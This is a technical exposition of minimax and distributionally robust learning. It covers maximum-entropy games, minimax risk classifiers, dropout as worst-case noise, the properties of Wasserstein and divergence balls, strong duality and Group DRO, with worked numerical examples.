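1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking a constraint, to each constraint on E[θ_i(Y)X]. The multipliers form a matrix A with one row A_i for each θ_i.
2. With A held fixed, nothing connects one input to another any more. For each x, nature picks the distribution of Y that maximises H(Y) + E[θ(Y)] · Ax. Let F(Ax) be this maximum.
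3. The tolerance ε_i lets nature move each average in whichever direction hurts most. This adds ε_i‖A_i‖_*, where the dual norm ‖·‖_* of a vector is its largest inner product with any vector of length at most 1.

Minimising over A then gives

max over Γ of H(Y|X) = min over A of [average over the training data of F(Ax) − θ(y) · Ax] + Σ ε_i‖A_i‖_*

The right-hand side is an ordinary learning problem, which minimises the average training loss plus a regularisation term that penalises large coefficients. Regularisation thus corresponds to uncertainty about the measured averages. In the example, if E[XY] is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the least favourable distribution has Y = X with probability 0.75, the coefficient falls from log 4 ≈ 1.386 to log 3 ≈ 1.099, and the guaranteed loss rises to 0.562 nats. Logistic regression on the original data with a penalty of 0.05 times the size of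 the coefficient gives the same answer.

With labels −1 and 1, let s be the linear score of an input and m = ys its margin, which is positive when the sign of the score matches the label. The choice of loss in the game then determines the method:

| Loss in the game | What nature maximises | Loss in the learning problem | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Conditional Shannon entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | Logistic regression |
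| Squared | Average variance of Y given X | Squared error | Linear regression |
| 0–1 | Error of the best guess | The largest of 0, (1 − m)/2 and −m | Maximum entropy machine |

With squared error, nature could make the variance of Y infinite, so Farnia and Tse cap the mean of Y² at each input. A large enough cap has no effect on the fitted rule. Without tolerance, the result is least squares. If the tolerance applies to each feature separately, the result is the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. In the example, least squares predicts 0.6x and has a risk of 0.64 under every distribution in Γ.

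### A classifier from 0–1 loss

The first two rows of the table recover methods that statisticians already used, but the third was new. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so the usual approach is to replace 0–1 loss with a convex substitute, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) of the support vector machine. In the minimax game the learner keeps 0–1 loss, and the problem is still convex because nature's set of distributions is convex and the learner may randomise.

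The resulting rule guesses 1 with probability (1 + s)/2 if the score s is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the guess is not random. In the example, the fitted score is x, so the learner always guesses Y = X and is wrong 20% of the time. Because 0–1 loss doesn't meet the continuity condition, Farnia and Tse prove separately that this rule is robust.

They tested the classifier on six two-class data sets from the public UCI repository. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained on a random 70% of the data and tested on the rest, choosing the strength of a squared penalty by validation within the training part. The table gives the error in per cent for their method, the support vector machine and the best of four other classifiers.

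| Data set | Maximum entropy machine | Support vector machine | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| credit | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| kr-vs-kp | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| promoters | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| votes | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| hepatitis | 17 | 20 | 17 |

The maximum entropy machine beat the support vector machine on five of the six data sets. It had the lowest error of all the classifiers on one data set and tied for the lowest on three. On artificial data with 200 examples and 10,000 features, its error was 20.0%, against 20.6% for the support vector machine. These results show that the minimax classifier was usable and about as accurate as its contemporaries. They have little bearing on current practice, because the data sets are small and all the classifiers are from before deep learning took over most such tasks.

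### If the learner may use only linear rules

In Farnia and Tse's game the learner may use any rule, and the robust rule has a linear score because of the constraints on E[θ_i(Y)X]. Restricting the learner to linear scores therefore changes neither the upper nor the lower value. The robust rule is still available, so the upper value stays the same. The lower value already equaled the upper value, and it can't fall when the learner has fewer rules or rise above the upper value.

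We learn much less from the restricted game, though. The risk of a logistic rule depends on P only through the distribution of X and the averages E[θ_i(Y)X]. If the tolerances are zero, these are the same throughout Γ, so each logistic rule has the same risk whichever distribution in Γ nature chooses. The same holds for linear rules under squared error if Γ also fixes E[Y²]. The theorem is interesting because it shows that the learner would gain nothing in the worst case by using a non-linear rule.

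The error added by restricting the learner to linear rules depends on Γ, the set of possible distributions. Suppose Γ contains only one distribution, in which X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². An unrestricted learner predicts Y perfectly. Among the rules that predict a multiple of x, the best always predicts 0, and its mean squared error is 2/3. With only one distribution in Γ, the upper and lower values of the restricted game are still equal, but both are 2/3 instead of zero.

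### If nature may also choose the inputs

Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, object to fixing the distribution of X because no finite sample gives it exactly, so the true distribution is never in Γ and the minimax value does not bound the true risk. The rule's predictions at inputs outside the training set also don't affect the game's value, because every distribution in Γ gives those inputs zero probability. The formula for the robust rule still gives predictions there, but only because we choose to extend the linear score to those inputs.

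Suppose X in the example can also take the values −2 and 2, although the training data contain only −1 and 1. The learner still knows E[XY] = 0.6 but nothing about the distribution of X. The worst distribution puts all the probability on −2 and 2. There Y needs to have the same sign as X only 65% of the time to keep E[XY] at 0.6, so the label is harder to predict. The robust log-odds are now about 0.310x.

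| Rule | Loss if X stays at −1 and 1 | Worst-case loss if X is free |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds 1.386x | 0.500 | 1.031 |
| Log-odds 0.310x | 0.612 | 0.647 |

The rule from the fixed-X game makes predictions that are far too confident on inputs absent from the training data. Guarding against such inputs raises the loss by 0.112 nats if they never appear. The right game depends on whether deployment inputs will resemble the training inputs.

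### Minimax risk classifiers

A minimax risk classifier is a robust rule for the second kind of game. Γ contains every joint distribution for which each component of E[Φ(X, Y)] is within a tolerance λ of its average in the training data, where Φ is a chosen vector of features of the input and label together. The distribution of X is free. The 2020 paper covers general losses, and Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, work out 0–1 loss in detail. If τ is the vector of training averages, the learner finds the coefficients μ that minimise

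1 − τ · μ + φ(μ) + λ · |μ|

Here φ(μ) is the largest value, over all inputs x and all non-empty sets C of labels, of

(Σ Φ(x, y) · μ − 1)/|C|, with the sum over the labels y in C

The maximum over x appears because nature can concentrate probability on whichever input is worst for the learner. If X is instead fixed to its empirical distribution, an average over the training inputs replaces the maximum, and the solution is the maximum entropy machine.

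In the example with inputs up to 2 in size, the worst-case probability of error rises from 0.2 to 0.35 once X is free to vary. The robust classifier is randomized. It always guesses the sign of X when X is −2 or 2, but only three times out of four when X is −1 or 1. A learner may prefer the deterministic version, which always guesses the sign. If X stays at −1 and 1, the deterministic version errs 20% of the time and the randomized one 35%, but in the worst case the deterministic version errs about 47% of the time. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that the deterministic version's true error is never more than twice that of the randomized one.

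Γ no longer fixes the distribution of X, so it can contain the true distribution. If the tolerance is wide enough to make this likely, the minimax value found in training is an upper bound on the true error with the chosen confidence. The tolerance shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the amount by which the true error exceeds the best minimax value for the same features. Farnia and Tse also bounded how much their rule loses by learning from a sample, but their bound is proportional to 1/(ε√n), so it doesn't improve with more data if ε shrinks like 1/√n.

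In practice, Mazuelas and colleagues relax the theory in two ways. They train with a tolerance of 0.3 times the standard error, because tolerances with a formal guarantee tend to be much wider than the actual error in the averages. The resulting bound is only approximate. They also search for the worst input only among the training inputs, so the worst-case distribution can reweight these inputs but can't include new ones, such as 2 in the example. They prove that the error from this shortcut vanishes as the sample grows.

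The experiments used ten UCI data sets, with 20 random splits each. The deterministic classifier, tuned by its own error bound, came within one percentage point of a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation on every data set. The random classifier was up to seven points worse. The bound differed from the actual error by around 0.05 for the random classifier and 0.1 for the deterministic one. This is a good result for a method that picks its settings without holding out any data, though the data sets were small and the comparison was with similar methods.

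Larger problems were hard to compute because the learning problem is a linear programme with one constraint for each pair of a training input and a non-empty set of labels. With 100 classes, that is about 10^30 constraints per input. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and features and repeatedly add those that the current solution violates most. They find the most violated constraint for an input by sorting the labels by score, without listing the sets.

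In the image experiments, a standard network, ResNet18, supplied the features, and the minimax method fitted only the final classifier. Training on MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits, took about 42 minutes, compared with 50 hours for the earlier method. Training on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 images in 100 classes, took about 27 hours, and the earlier method could not finish within the time and memory limits. With two classes, training was about ten times faster on data sets with many examples and about twice as fast on those that also had many features.

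### Dropout as the worst noise

Nature can also corrupt the features and leave the labels unchanged. Dropout is a training method that deletes randomly chosen features from each example so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves that dropout solves a minimax game.

The learner in this game must use a generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Nature starts from a reference distribution, such as the training data, and multiplies each feature by its own random factor. The factors are independent of each other and of the data, have mean 1, and lie between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), where 0 ≤ δ < 1. The learner knows the distribution of the factors but not their values.

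For every choice of coefficients, the worst-case noise is dropout noise, in which each factor is 0 with probability δ and 1/(1 − δ) otherwise. The proof relies on the loss being a convex function of the linear score.

1. Fix the data and all the factors except one. The loss is a convex function of the remaining factor.
2. On the interval from 0 to 1/(1 − δ), a convex function lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends.
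3. The expected height of that line depends only on the factor's mean, which is always 1. Noise that falls only on the two ends reaches this height, and no other noise can exceed it.
4. Replace the factors by dropout noise one at a time. No replacement lowers the expected loss.

Since one distribution P* is worst for every predictor, the upper value is the smallest risk under P*. The lower value is at least that, because nature could choose P* when it moves first. The two values are therefore equal, and the best coefficients for P* form a saddle point with it. This argument doesn't need a minimax theorem, which matters because nature's set isn't convex. A mixture of two distributions with independent factors generally has dependent factors.

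In the example with X = ±1 and logarithmic loss, dropout with δ = 0.5 removes the feature half the time, and the learner's lowest possible loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The other half of the time the feature doubles, and the best log-odds at ±2 are still ±1.386, so the fitted coefficient is 0.693, half the original. The training loss is 0.597 nats, and the rule's loss is no higher under any other noise that nature could have chosen. Without noise, the same rule has a loss of 0.544 nats. Dropout also shrinks the coefficients in linear regression. It adds δ/(1 − δ) times the mean square of each feature to the diagonal of the matrix in the least-squares formula, much as ridge regression adds a constant.

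The guarantee covers only distributions that multiplicative noise can produce from the training data. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that these generally don't include the true distribution, however large δ is. They therefore choose δ by how often the training loss is at least as large as the true expected loss. For ordinary maximum likelihood on a large sample, this happens only about half the time. Setting δ to a suitable constant divided by √n makes it happen with any chosen probability, such as 95%. People mostly use dropout in neural networks, where the theorem covers much less. Blanchet and colleagues extend it to dropout on the hidden units of a class of networks with a single hidden layer.

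## Which sets of distributions around a data set meet the conditions?

A learner with a data set usually builds Γ in one of three ways. A moment set contains every distribution with specified averages, such as a given mean. A divergence ball contains every distribution whose probabilities are close to those of a reference distribution Q, which is often the data set with equal weight on each example. An optimal-transport ball contains every distribution that can be made from Q by moving probability within a limit on the total transport cost.

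If the data must lie in a bounded closed set, every weakly closed Γ is weakly compact. Weak compactness takes more work to check when the data can be unbounded. Kuhn and colleagues use Prohorov's theorem to check it for each of the common sets.

### Moment sets

If Γ contains every distribution on the real line with mean 0, it isn't tight, because it includes the distributions that put probability 1/2 on each of −R and R, however large R is. If Γ instead contains every distribution on the nonnegative reals with mean 1, it is tight, because by Markov's inequality the probability of exceeding 1/ε is at most ε. But it isn't weakly closed. The distributions that put probability 1/n on n and the rest on 0 all have mean 1, while their weak limit has mean 0.

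Fixing the variance as well makes Γ tight, but a sequence in Γ can still have a limit with zero variance, because the variance can come from a vanishing probability on ever more distant points. For example, the distribution with probability 1/(2n²) on each of −n and n and the rest on 0 has variance 1 for every n, but it converges to the point mass at 0 as n grows.

The remedy is to bound the moment instead of fixing it. The distributions with E|Z|ᵖ ≤ R form a weakly compact set for any positive p and R. This change often leaves every predictor's worst-case risk the same. For example, every distribution with mean 0 and variance at most 1 is a limit of distributions with mean 0 and variance exactly 1. If the loss is continuous and bounded below, the risk under a limit distribution never exceeds the limit of the risks, so adding the distributions with smaller variance can't raise the worst-case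 risk.

Moment sets are convex if the permitted averages form a convex set. Bounding the variance while the mean is free to vary does not give a convex set, since a point mass at −1 and a point mass at 1 both have variance 0, but their equal mixture has variance 1. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye avoided this problem in 2010 by bounding the average squared distance from a fixed centre, which is linear in the distribution.

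### Divergence balls

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius r contains every P with KL(P, Q) ≤ r. It is convex and weakly closed. It is also weakly compact, even when the data are unbounded, because an event with a tiny probability under Q has a small probability under every P in the ball. With r = 0.1, for example, an event of probability 0.001 under Q has probability at most about 0.037 under P. A bounded set that holds nearly all of Q's probability therefore holds nearly all of P's.

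The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A ball of radius 0.1 in this distance is convex and weakly closed, but it isn't tight if the data can take unbounded values, because a distribution in the ball can put a tenth of its probability arbitrarily far away.

This can create a duality gap. In the earlier game, the learner names a positive integer a and loses 1 if the outcome is at least a. Let Q put all its probability on 0, and let Γ be the total variation ball of radius 0.1 around Q. A learner who moves first has a worst-case expected loss of 0.1, because nature can move probability 0.1 to a. The lower value is still 0, and randomising doesn't help, for the same reasons as before.

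Neither a KL ball nor a total variation ball suits every data set. If Q is a finite sample, a KL ball around it contains only reweightings of its examples. If the true distribution is continuous, its KL divergence from the sample is infinite and its total variation distance from the sample is 1, the largest possible. The robust guarantee then doesn't directly cover the true distribution at any useful radius.

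### Optimal-transport balls

Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from z′ to z. The transport cost between Q and P is the lowest total cost of rearranging Q into P, and Γ contains every P whose transport cost from Q is at most a budget B. If c is the p-th power of the distance, the p-th root of the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance of type p, and Γ is the Wasserstein ball of radius r around Q when B = rᵖ.

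These balls are convex, since mixing two transport plans from Q gives a plan for the mixture, with the average of their transport costs. A Wasserstein ball is also weakly compact if E_Q[|Z|ᵖ] is finite. The triangle inequality then bounds the p-th moments of its members, so the ball is tight, and it is weakly closed because the distance is weakly lower semicontinuous. In the integer game above, a type-1 ball of radius 0.1 lets nature put at most 0.1/a of the probability on integers from a upwards. The learner can make this bound as small as desired by increasing a, so both values are 0.

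Shafiee and colleagues prove weak compactness for more general costs, which need not be symmetric or convex. Their result holds if Q has a finite average cost of transport to some point and c(z, z′) is at least d(z, z′)ᵖ for some distance d whose balls are compact. Total variation is a transport cost in which every move costs 1 regardless of its length, so it fails the second condition on unbounded data.

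| Ambiguity set on unbounded data | Convex | Weakly closed | Weakly compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed mean and variance | Yes | No | No |
| p-th moment at most R | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total variation ball, radius below 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein ball of type p | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Q has a finite p-th moment |

Balls that let nature move every input by up to a fixed distance are also weakly compact, whatever Q is.

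### Two results called duality

In robust optimisation, "strong duality" refers to two different results. The first is that the upper and lower values are equal, so the players can move in either order without changing the value. The second is that the worst-case risk of a fixed predictor can be written as a simpler problem.

For a transport ball with a positive budget, the fixed-predictor result is

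sup over P in Γ of R(P, f) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λB + E_Q[ sup over z of (ℓ(f, z) − λc(z, Z′)) ]

where Z′ follows Q. The number λ is a price for transport. At each data point, nature moves to wherever the loss minus the price of the move is largest. The left-hand side can't exceed the right, because for every P in Γ the transport costs at most B, so charging nature λ per unit and handing it λB in advance leaves it no worse off. Shafiee and colleagues quote conditions under which the two sides are equal: c must be lower semicontinuous, and the loss must be upper semicontinuous in the data and integrable under Q.

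The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. Checking whether a given distribution belongs to the ball is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, but the formula's right-hand side is often easy to compute.

Moment sets have a similar formula. If Γ fixes E[t(Z)] = τ, the learner looks for the function β₀ + βt(z) that lies on or above the loss everywhere and has the smallest expected value, β₀ + βτ. Markov's inequality is an example. If Z is never negative and has mean 1, and the loss is 1 when Z ≥ 4 and 0 otherwise, the line z/4 lies on or above the loss, so the worst-case risk is at most 1/4. The distribution with probability 3/4 on 0 and 1/4 on 4 has a risk of exactly 1/4.

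The strong duality formula for a fixed predictor does not require the loss to be convex in the prediction. In the earlier game with the loss −(Y − a)², nature may choose any probability that Y = 1. The set Γ of these distributions is a transport ball of radius 1/2 around a fair coin, if changing the outcome has transport cost 1. The formula gives the correct worst-case risk for every a. For a = 0.3, for example, it gives −0.09, at λ = 0. Yet the upper value of the game is −0.25 and the lower value is −0.5, so strong duality for a fixed predictor does not imply that the order of moves is irrelevant.

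### Exchanging the players

Theorem 2.8 of Shafiee and colleagues, which has three parts, covers exchanging the minimum and maximum for transport balls. The learner chooses a parameter vector θ from a closed convex set, and the loss is convex in θ for every data point, as in linear and logistic regression.

| Part | Conditions on the learner's side | Conditions on nature's side | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
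| (i) | Loss lower semicontinuous in θ, with negative values under control; under some P in Γ, the θ with risk below any given number form a compact set; some θ has a finite worst-case risk | None beyond a convex Γ | Equal values, robust predictor |
| (ii) | None beyond convexity | Γ weakly compact; loss upper semicontinuous in the data and growing more slowly than the transport cost; some P has a lowest risk above −∞ | Equal values, least favourable distribution |
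| (iii) | All of the above | All of the above | Saddle point |

As in Fan's theorem, only one side needs to be compact, and an optimal choice exists on that side. Total variation balls on unbounded data can therefore still satisfy part (i) if some θ has a finite worst-case risk.

The compactness condition in part (i) has to hold under only one member of Γ, which need not be Q. Suppose half the data have x = 1 and label 1, and the other half have x = −1 and label −1. Logistic regression with coefficient θ has loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) on these data, which keeps falling as θ grows, so no coefficient is best. Now let Γ contain every distribution obtained by moving the inputs an average distance of at most 0.1, with labels fixed. Some of these distributions have a few examples on the wrong side of 0, where a large coefficient gives a large loss. The worst-case risk for positive θ is log(1 + e^(−θ))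 + 0.1θ, which is smallest at θ = log 9 ≈ 2.20.

### Why the loss must grow more slowly than the transport cost

Part (ii) assumes that the transport cost is at least the p-th power of a distance d, and that the loss grows no faster than some power of d below p. Without this growth condition, the risk may not be upper semicontinuous on Γ even if Γ is weakly compact.

Let Q put all its probability on 0, let the learner predict a number θ, and let the loss be √(1 + (z − θ)²) − 1, which behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones. Let Γ be the type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r around Q, which consists of the distributions with E|Z| ≤ r. For θ = 0 the loss is √(1 + z²) − 1, which is less than |z| unless z = 0, so the risk of θ = 0 is below r under every distribution in Γ.

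Putting probability r/n on the value n gives a risk that approaches r as n grows. With r = 1, the risk is 0.905 for n = 10 and 0.990 for n = 100. These distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0, under which the risk is 0. The supremum of the risk is r, but no distribution attains it. The fixed-predictor formula also gives r, because its inner supremum is infinite for any multiplier λ below 1 and 0 for any λ of at least 1, so the minimum is at λ = 1.

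Nature can also split the mass r/n equally between −n and n. By symmetry, the learner's best reply is then θ = 0, so the lower value is also r. The two values are equal and θ = 0 is robust, as part (i) guarantees, but no distribution is least favourable.

With a type-2 ball of the same radius, Γ contains the distributions with E[Z²] ≤ r². The square root is concave, so the risk of θ = 0 is at most √(1 + r²) − 1, or about 0.414 for r = 1. The distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of −r and r attains this bound and is least favourable.

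Logistic regression with a type-1 ball can lack a least favourable distribution, as in the unattained example. The logistic loss is always slightly less steep than the straight line it approaches, so in the example with x = ±1 nature can always increase the expected loss by moving a smaller probability further, and no distribution is least favourable unless the inputs are bounded. The growth rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the hinge loss of the support vector machine reaches its full slope at a finite point, and a least favourable distribution can then exist even though the loss and the transport cost grow at the same rate.

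If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, the robust problem becomes useless because every predictor has an infinite worst-case risk. For example, with squared error and a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 1, moving probability 1/n a distance n stays within the ball and adds about n to the risk, and n can be arbitrarily large.

A loss can also become infinite at a finite point. Shafiee and colleagues consider an investor whose loss is minus the logarithm of a portfolio's return. Any ordinary Wasserstein ball contains distributions with some probability of every asset becoming worthless, where the loss is infinite. They replace the distance with the sum of |log(z/z′)| over the assets, which puts zero infinitely far from any positive return. The worst-case risk then becomes finite, but part (ii) still doesn't apply because the loss grows as fast as this distance.

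### Squared error and Gaussian distributions

Squared error with a type-2 ball is a boundary case of the growth rule, but a least favourable distribution still exists if Q is Gaussian and the learner predicts one part of Z from another.

1. Restrict the learner to affine predictors, meaning linear functions plus a constant. Part (i) of the theorem then gives equal values.
2. Take any P in Γ, and let G be the Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. G also belongs to Γ, because the type-2 distance between two distributions with given means and covariances is smallest when both are Gaussian.
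3. Every affine predictor has the same risk under G as under P. Under G, no predictor of any kind beats the best affine one.
4. So nature loses nothing by using only Gaussian distributions, and against those the learner gains nothing from non-affine predictors. The restricted and unrestricted games have the same value.

As an example, the learner sees Y = b + e and predicts b. Under Q, the signal b has variance 1 and the noise e has variance 4, both have mean zero, and they are independent. The ordinary best predictor is 0.2Y. The error of the predictor aY is (1 − a)b − ae, and for a ball of radius 0.5 its worst-case risk is

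( √((1 − a)² + 4a²) + 0.5 √((1 − a)² + a²) )²

This is smallest at a ≈ 0.256, where it is about 1.68, compared with 1.71 for the ordinary predictor. Under Q itself, the robust predictor has a risk of 0.82, and the ordinary predictor has a risk of 0.80.

With a KL ball around the same Q, the predictor stays at 0.2Y for every radius. The worst distribution in the ball increases the spread of b given Y without changing its mean, and the predictor depends only on that mean. Zhang and colleagues cite this result from earlier work as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls.

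The proof of the minimax theorem for Gaussian process regression first restricts the unknown function to finitely many components, then lets the number of components grow. The saddle point is unique below a certain radius. The transport cost penalises changes to the rapidly varying components of the function, and the size of this penalty determines how much roughness nature can add. Nature typically can't add any within a KL ball, because every distribution in the ball must share the sample-path properties of Q. In numerical experiments, the least favourable Gaussian process was more uncertain than Q mainly in regions with few observations.

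### Computing a saddle point

When Q is a finite sample, convex optimisation can find both halves of the saddle point. Shafiee and colleagues assume that the transport cost is convex in the destination and that the loss is the largest of finitely many functions, each convex in θ and concave in the data. The set of parameters and the set of possible data points must also be convex.

Adding θ as a minimisation variable to the fixed-predictor formula gives the learner's programme. Nature maximises the generalised entropy, which is an infimum over all predictors and not linear in P, but it is enough to consider distributions that split each data point into at most one piece per function in the loss. Nature's programme has a probability q and a vector ξ for each piece, which moves by ξ/q. If a solution has q = 0 and a non-zero ξ, it describes a sequence of ever worse distributions rather than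 a single worst one. Along this sequence, the piece goes to infinity as its probability vanishes, as in the example of the type-1 ball. This can't happen if the data are bounded or the cost grows faster than linearly.

For a support vector machine with fixed labels, the learner's programme minimises the average hinge loss plus the budget times the size of θ. Take the same data as before, x = ±1 with matching labels, and a budget of 0.2. The learner minimises max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.2θ over positive θ, so θ = 1 and the value is 0.2. All of the following moves by nature cost 0.2 and are worst for θ = 1:

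| Nature's move | Risk of θ = 1 | Lowest risk of any θ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every input from ±1 to ±0.8 | 0.2 | 0, at θ = 1.25 |
| Shift a tenth of all examples from 1 to 0, and a tenth from −1 to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shift a tenth of all examples from 1 to −1, keeping the label 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The small shift of every input hurts only this classifier. The moves in the other two rows, and similar moves, are least favourable because they put examples where no classifier can be both confident and correct.

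An image experiment by Shafiee and colleagues makes the same difference visible. They trained a linear support vector machine on ten MNIST images, each a handwritten 3 or 8. Nature could change the pixel values within the range 0 to 1 but not the labels. For several budgets, they computed the robust classifier, one worst distribution for that classifier, and one least favourable distribution.

In the distribution that was worst only for the classifier, the altered images differed from the originals in a few pixels that looked like noise. In the least favourable distribution, some images appeared to show a different digit. At every positive budget, one training image of an 8 was altered to look like a 3 but kept the label 8. Shafiee and colleagues suggest that this is because nature has to fool every possible classifier at once.

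The table supports that explanation, but the experiment is small. It used ten images and a linear classifier, and the authors themselves judged that the images could deceive a person. The programme for the worst distribution usually has many solutions, so a different solver might return images that look different.

Least favourable distributions also interest people who generate adversarial examples, the altered inputs that make a model fail. Examples built against one model often fool others, but they are not guaranteed to. A least favourable distribution depends on the whole class of predictors, not on one trained model, so every predictor in the class has a risk of at least the game's value under that distribution.

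### Several data sources

A small hospital may have a few records of its own and many from a large medical centre whose patients are different. Each source gives its own set of distributions. Şen and colleagues let Γ be the intersection of these sets, so that nature can choose only distributions consistent with every source.

An intersection of convex, weakly closed sets is convex and weakly closed, and it is weakly compact if at least one of the sets is. If the data are bounded, the loss is continuous and the learner's problem is convex, then by Fan's theorem the two values are equal and a least favourable distribution exists. Each added source shrinks Γ, so it either lowers the upper value or leaves it unchanged.

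Computing with Wasserstein balls around samples from several sources is difficult. The known exact methods consider every combination of one example from each source, so three sources of 100 examples each give a million combinations. Even deciding whether type-2 balls have any distribution in common is NP-hard when the number of sources and the dimension of the data can both grow.

The duality theorem of Şen and colleagues applies to a fixed predictor. It splits the loss into one function per source, with the functions adding up to at least the loss everywhere, and nature then maximises each function's expectation over that source's set alone. The best split is hard to find, so they give each source a fixed share of the loss plus a quadratic function of the data, and choose the quadratic functions to sum to zero. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The bound is exact if the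 loss is quadratic and the sets are type-2 balls around Gaussian distributions with invertible covariance matrices, where again only the means and covariances matter.

In the experiments, the bound stayed close to the exact value wherever both could be computed. For a classifier trained from noisy averages and histograms, using all the sources together instead of one source's set roughly halved the shortfall from the best possible performance.

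A learner who uses this method should check that the sets overlap. If they don't, Γ is empty and the robust problem has no meaning, but the upper bound can still be finite. For Wasserstein balls, a simple way to ensure overlap is to pick one plausible distribution and make every radius large enough that each ball contains it.

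## What if the possible distributions are a finite list of groups?

Şen and colleagues combine records from several hospitals to narrow down the distribution of a single one, but a learner may instead need one predictor that works in every hospital. Γ is then a list of distributions P₁, …, P_K, one for each hospital or other group, and a robust predictor minimises the largest of the K risks. Machine-learning researchers call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. In the usual setting, which *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* also uses, the learner knows the group of each training example, but the predictor doesn't take the group of a new case as input.

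Adding mixtures of the groups does not change any predictor's worst-case risk, so nature can choose weights w₁, …, w_K that are non-negative and sum to 1. Its payoff is Σ w_k R(P_k, f). The set of weight vectors is convex and compact for any group distributions P_k. If the risks are finite and the conditions on the learner in Fan's theorem also hold, the upper and lower values are equal and least favourable weights w* exist.

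A predictor f* and weights w* form a saddle point exactly when

- f* minimises the average risk with weights w*;
- all groups with positive weight have the same risk under f*;
- no group has a higher risk than these.

The last two conditions hold because nature maximizes the weighted average risk, and giving weight to any group whose risk is below the maximum lowers that average. A robust predictor is therefore an ordinary weighted fit, once we know the weights.

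### Two hospitals with different slopes

Suppose a feature X has mean 0 and variance 1 in two hospitals. The outcome is X in hospital A and 3X plus noise with variance 3 in hospital B. The learner predicts βX under squared error, so the risk is (β − 1)² in A and (β − 3)² + 3 in B.

| Slope β | Risk in A | Risk in B | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.75 | 3.0625 | 3.0625 | 3.0625 |
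| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The two risks are equal at β = 2.75, and moving the slope either way raises one of them, so 2.75 is robust. If B has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, the best slope for the mixture is 1 + 2w, which equals 2.75 when w = 7/8. The mixture's risk at its best slope is 4w(1 − w) + 3w, which is also largest at w = 7/8, where it equals 3.0625. The least favourable weights are therefore 1/8 on A and 7/8 on B.

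A learner who knew the hospital would use slope 1 in A and slope 3 in B, for a worst-case risk of 3. Without knowing the hospital, the lowest worst-case risk the learner can achieve is 0.0625 higher. This difference is also the duality gap if nature can't mix the two hospitals.

The noise in B pulls the slope towards 3, although no predictor can remove that noise. If the noise variance in B exceeds that in A by g, the robust slope is 2 + g/4 until g reaches 4. From there on the slope is 3 and all the weight is on B, so the data from A have no influence on the predictor. Hospital A then has an avoidable error of 4. (A learner judged by regret would choose slope 2 whatever the noise.)

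### Averaging the groups' own predictors

Let m_k(x) be the mean outcome in group k for patients with features x. Under squared error,

R(P_k, f) = E_k[(f(X) − m_k(X))²] + the average noise variance in group k

If the features have the same distribution in every group, the best reply to weights w is f(x) = Σ w_k m_k(x). The robust predictor is a weighted average of the groups' best predictors. The learner can fit each group separately and then search over the K − 1 free weights, however complicated the fitted functions are. The same formula holds for logarithmic loss if m_k(x) is the vector of label probabilities given x in group k and the learner may use any prediction rule.

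If the features have different distributions, with densities p_k, the best reply is

f(x) = Σ w_k p_k(x) m_k(x) / Σ w_k p_k(x)

The weight of group k at x is now the probability that a patient with features x came from group k, when the groups have overall shares w. If no value of x occurs in more than one group, f(x) always uses the predictor for the patient's own group, and the groups don't conflict.

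A learner restricted to slopes averages the groups' slopes, multiplying each group's weight by the variance of its feature. If the feature in hospital A has variance 4, the risk there becomes 4(β − 1)². The robust slope is then 2, where both risks are 4, and the least favourable weights are 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B. Averaging the slopes with these weights alone would give 2.6, but multiplying the weights by the variances makes them equal, which gives 2.

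### Mixing only the labels

Often the learner has unlabelled records from the hospital that will use the predictor. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use these records to fix the distribution of the features. The possible distributions then differ only in how they mix the groups' distributions of the label given the features. If the features have the same distribution in every group and at that hospital, this is ordinary Group DRO.

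Otherwise the two methods can give different predictors. If the feature has variance 1 at the target hospital and 4 in A, as above, Group DRO gives slope 2, which has a risk of 4 on the target's patients if their outcomes behave as in B. The conditional method gives slope 2.75, with a worst-case risk of 3.0625. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, the conditional method had a lower worst-case risk than both Group DRO and a model fitted to the pooled data. This is expected, because they measured the risk that their method minimises.

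Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss of logistic regression with two or more classes. Here the payoff has the form

θ · Σ w_k μ_k + S(θ)

where θ holds the coefficients, S depends only on the target's features, and μ_k is minus the average product of the features and the label indicators when the labels follow group k. The payoff is linear in the weights and strictly convex in θ, so the robust θ* is unique. Guo and colleagues show that it is also the ordinary cross-entropy fit for some fixed weights, though unlike with squared error there is no closed formula for it.

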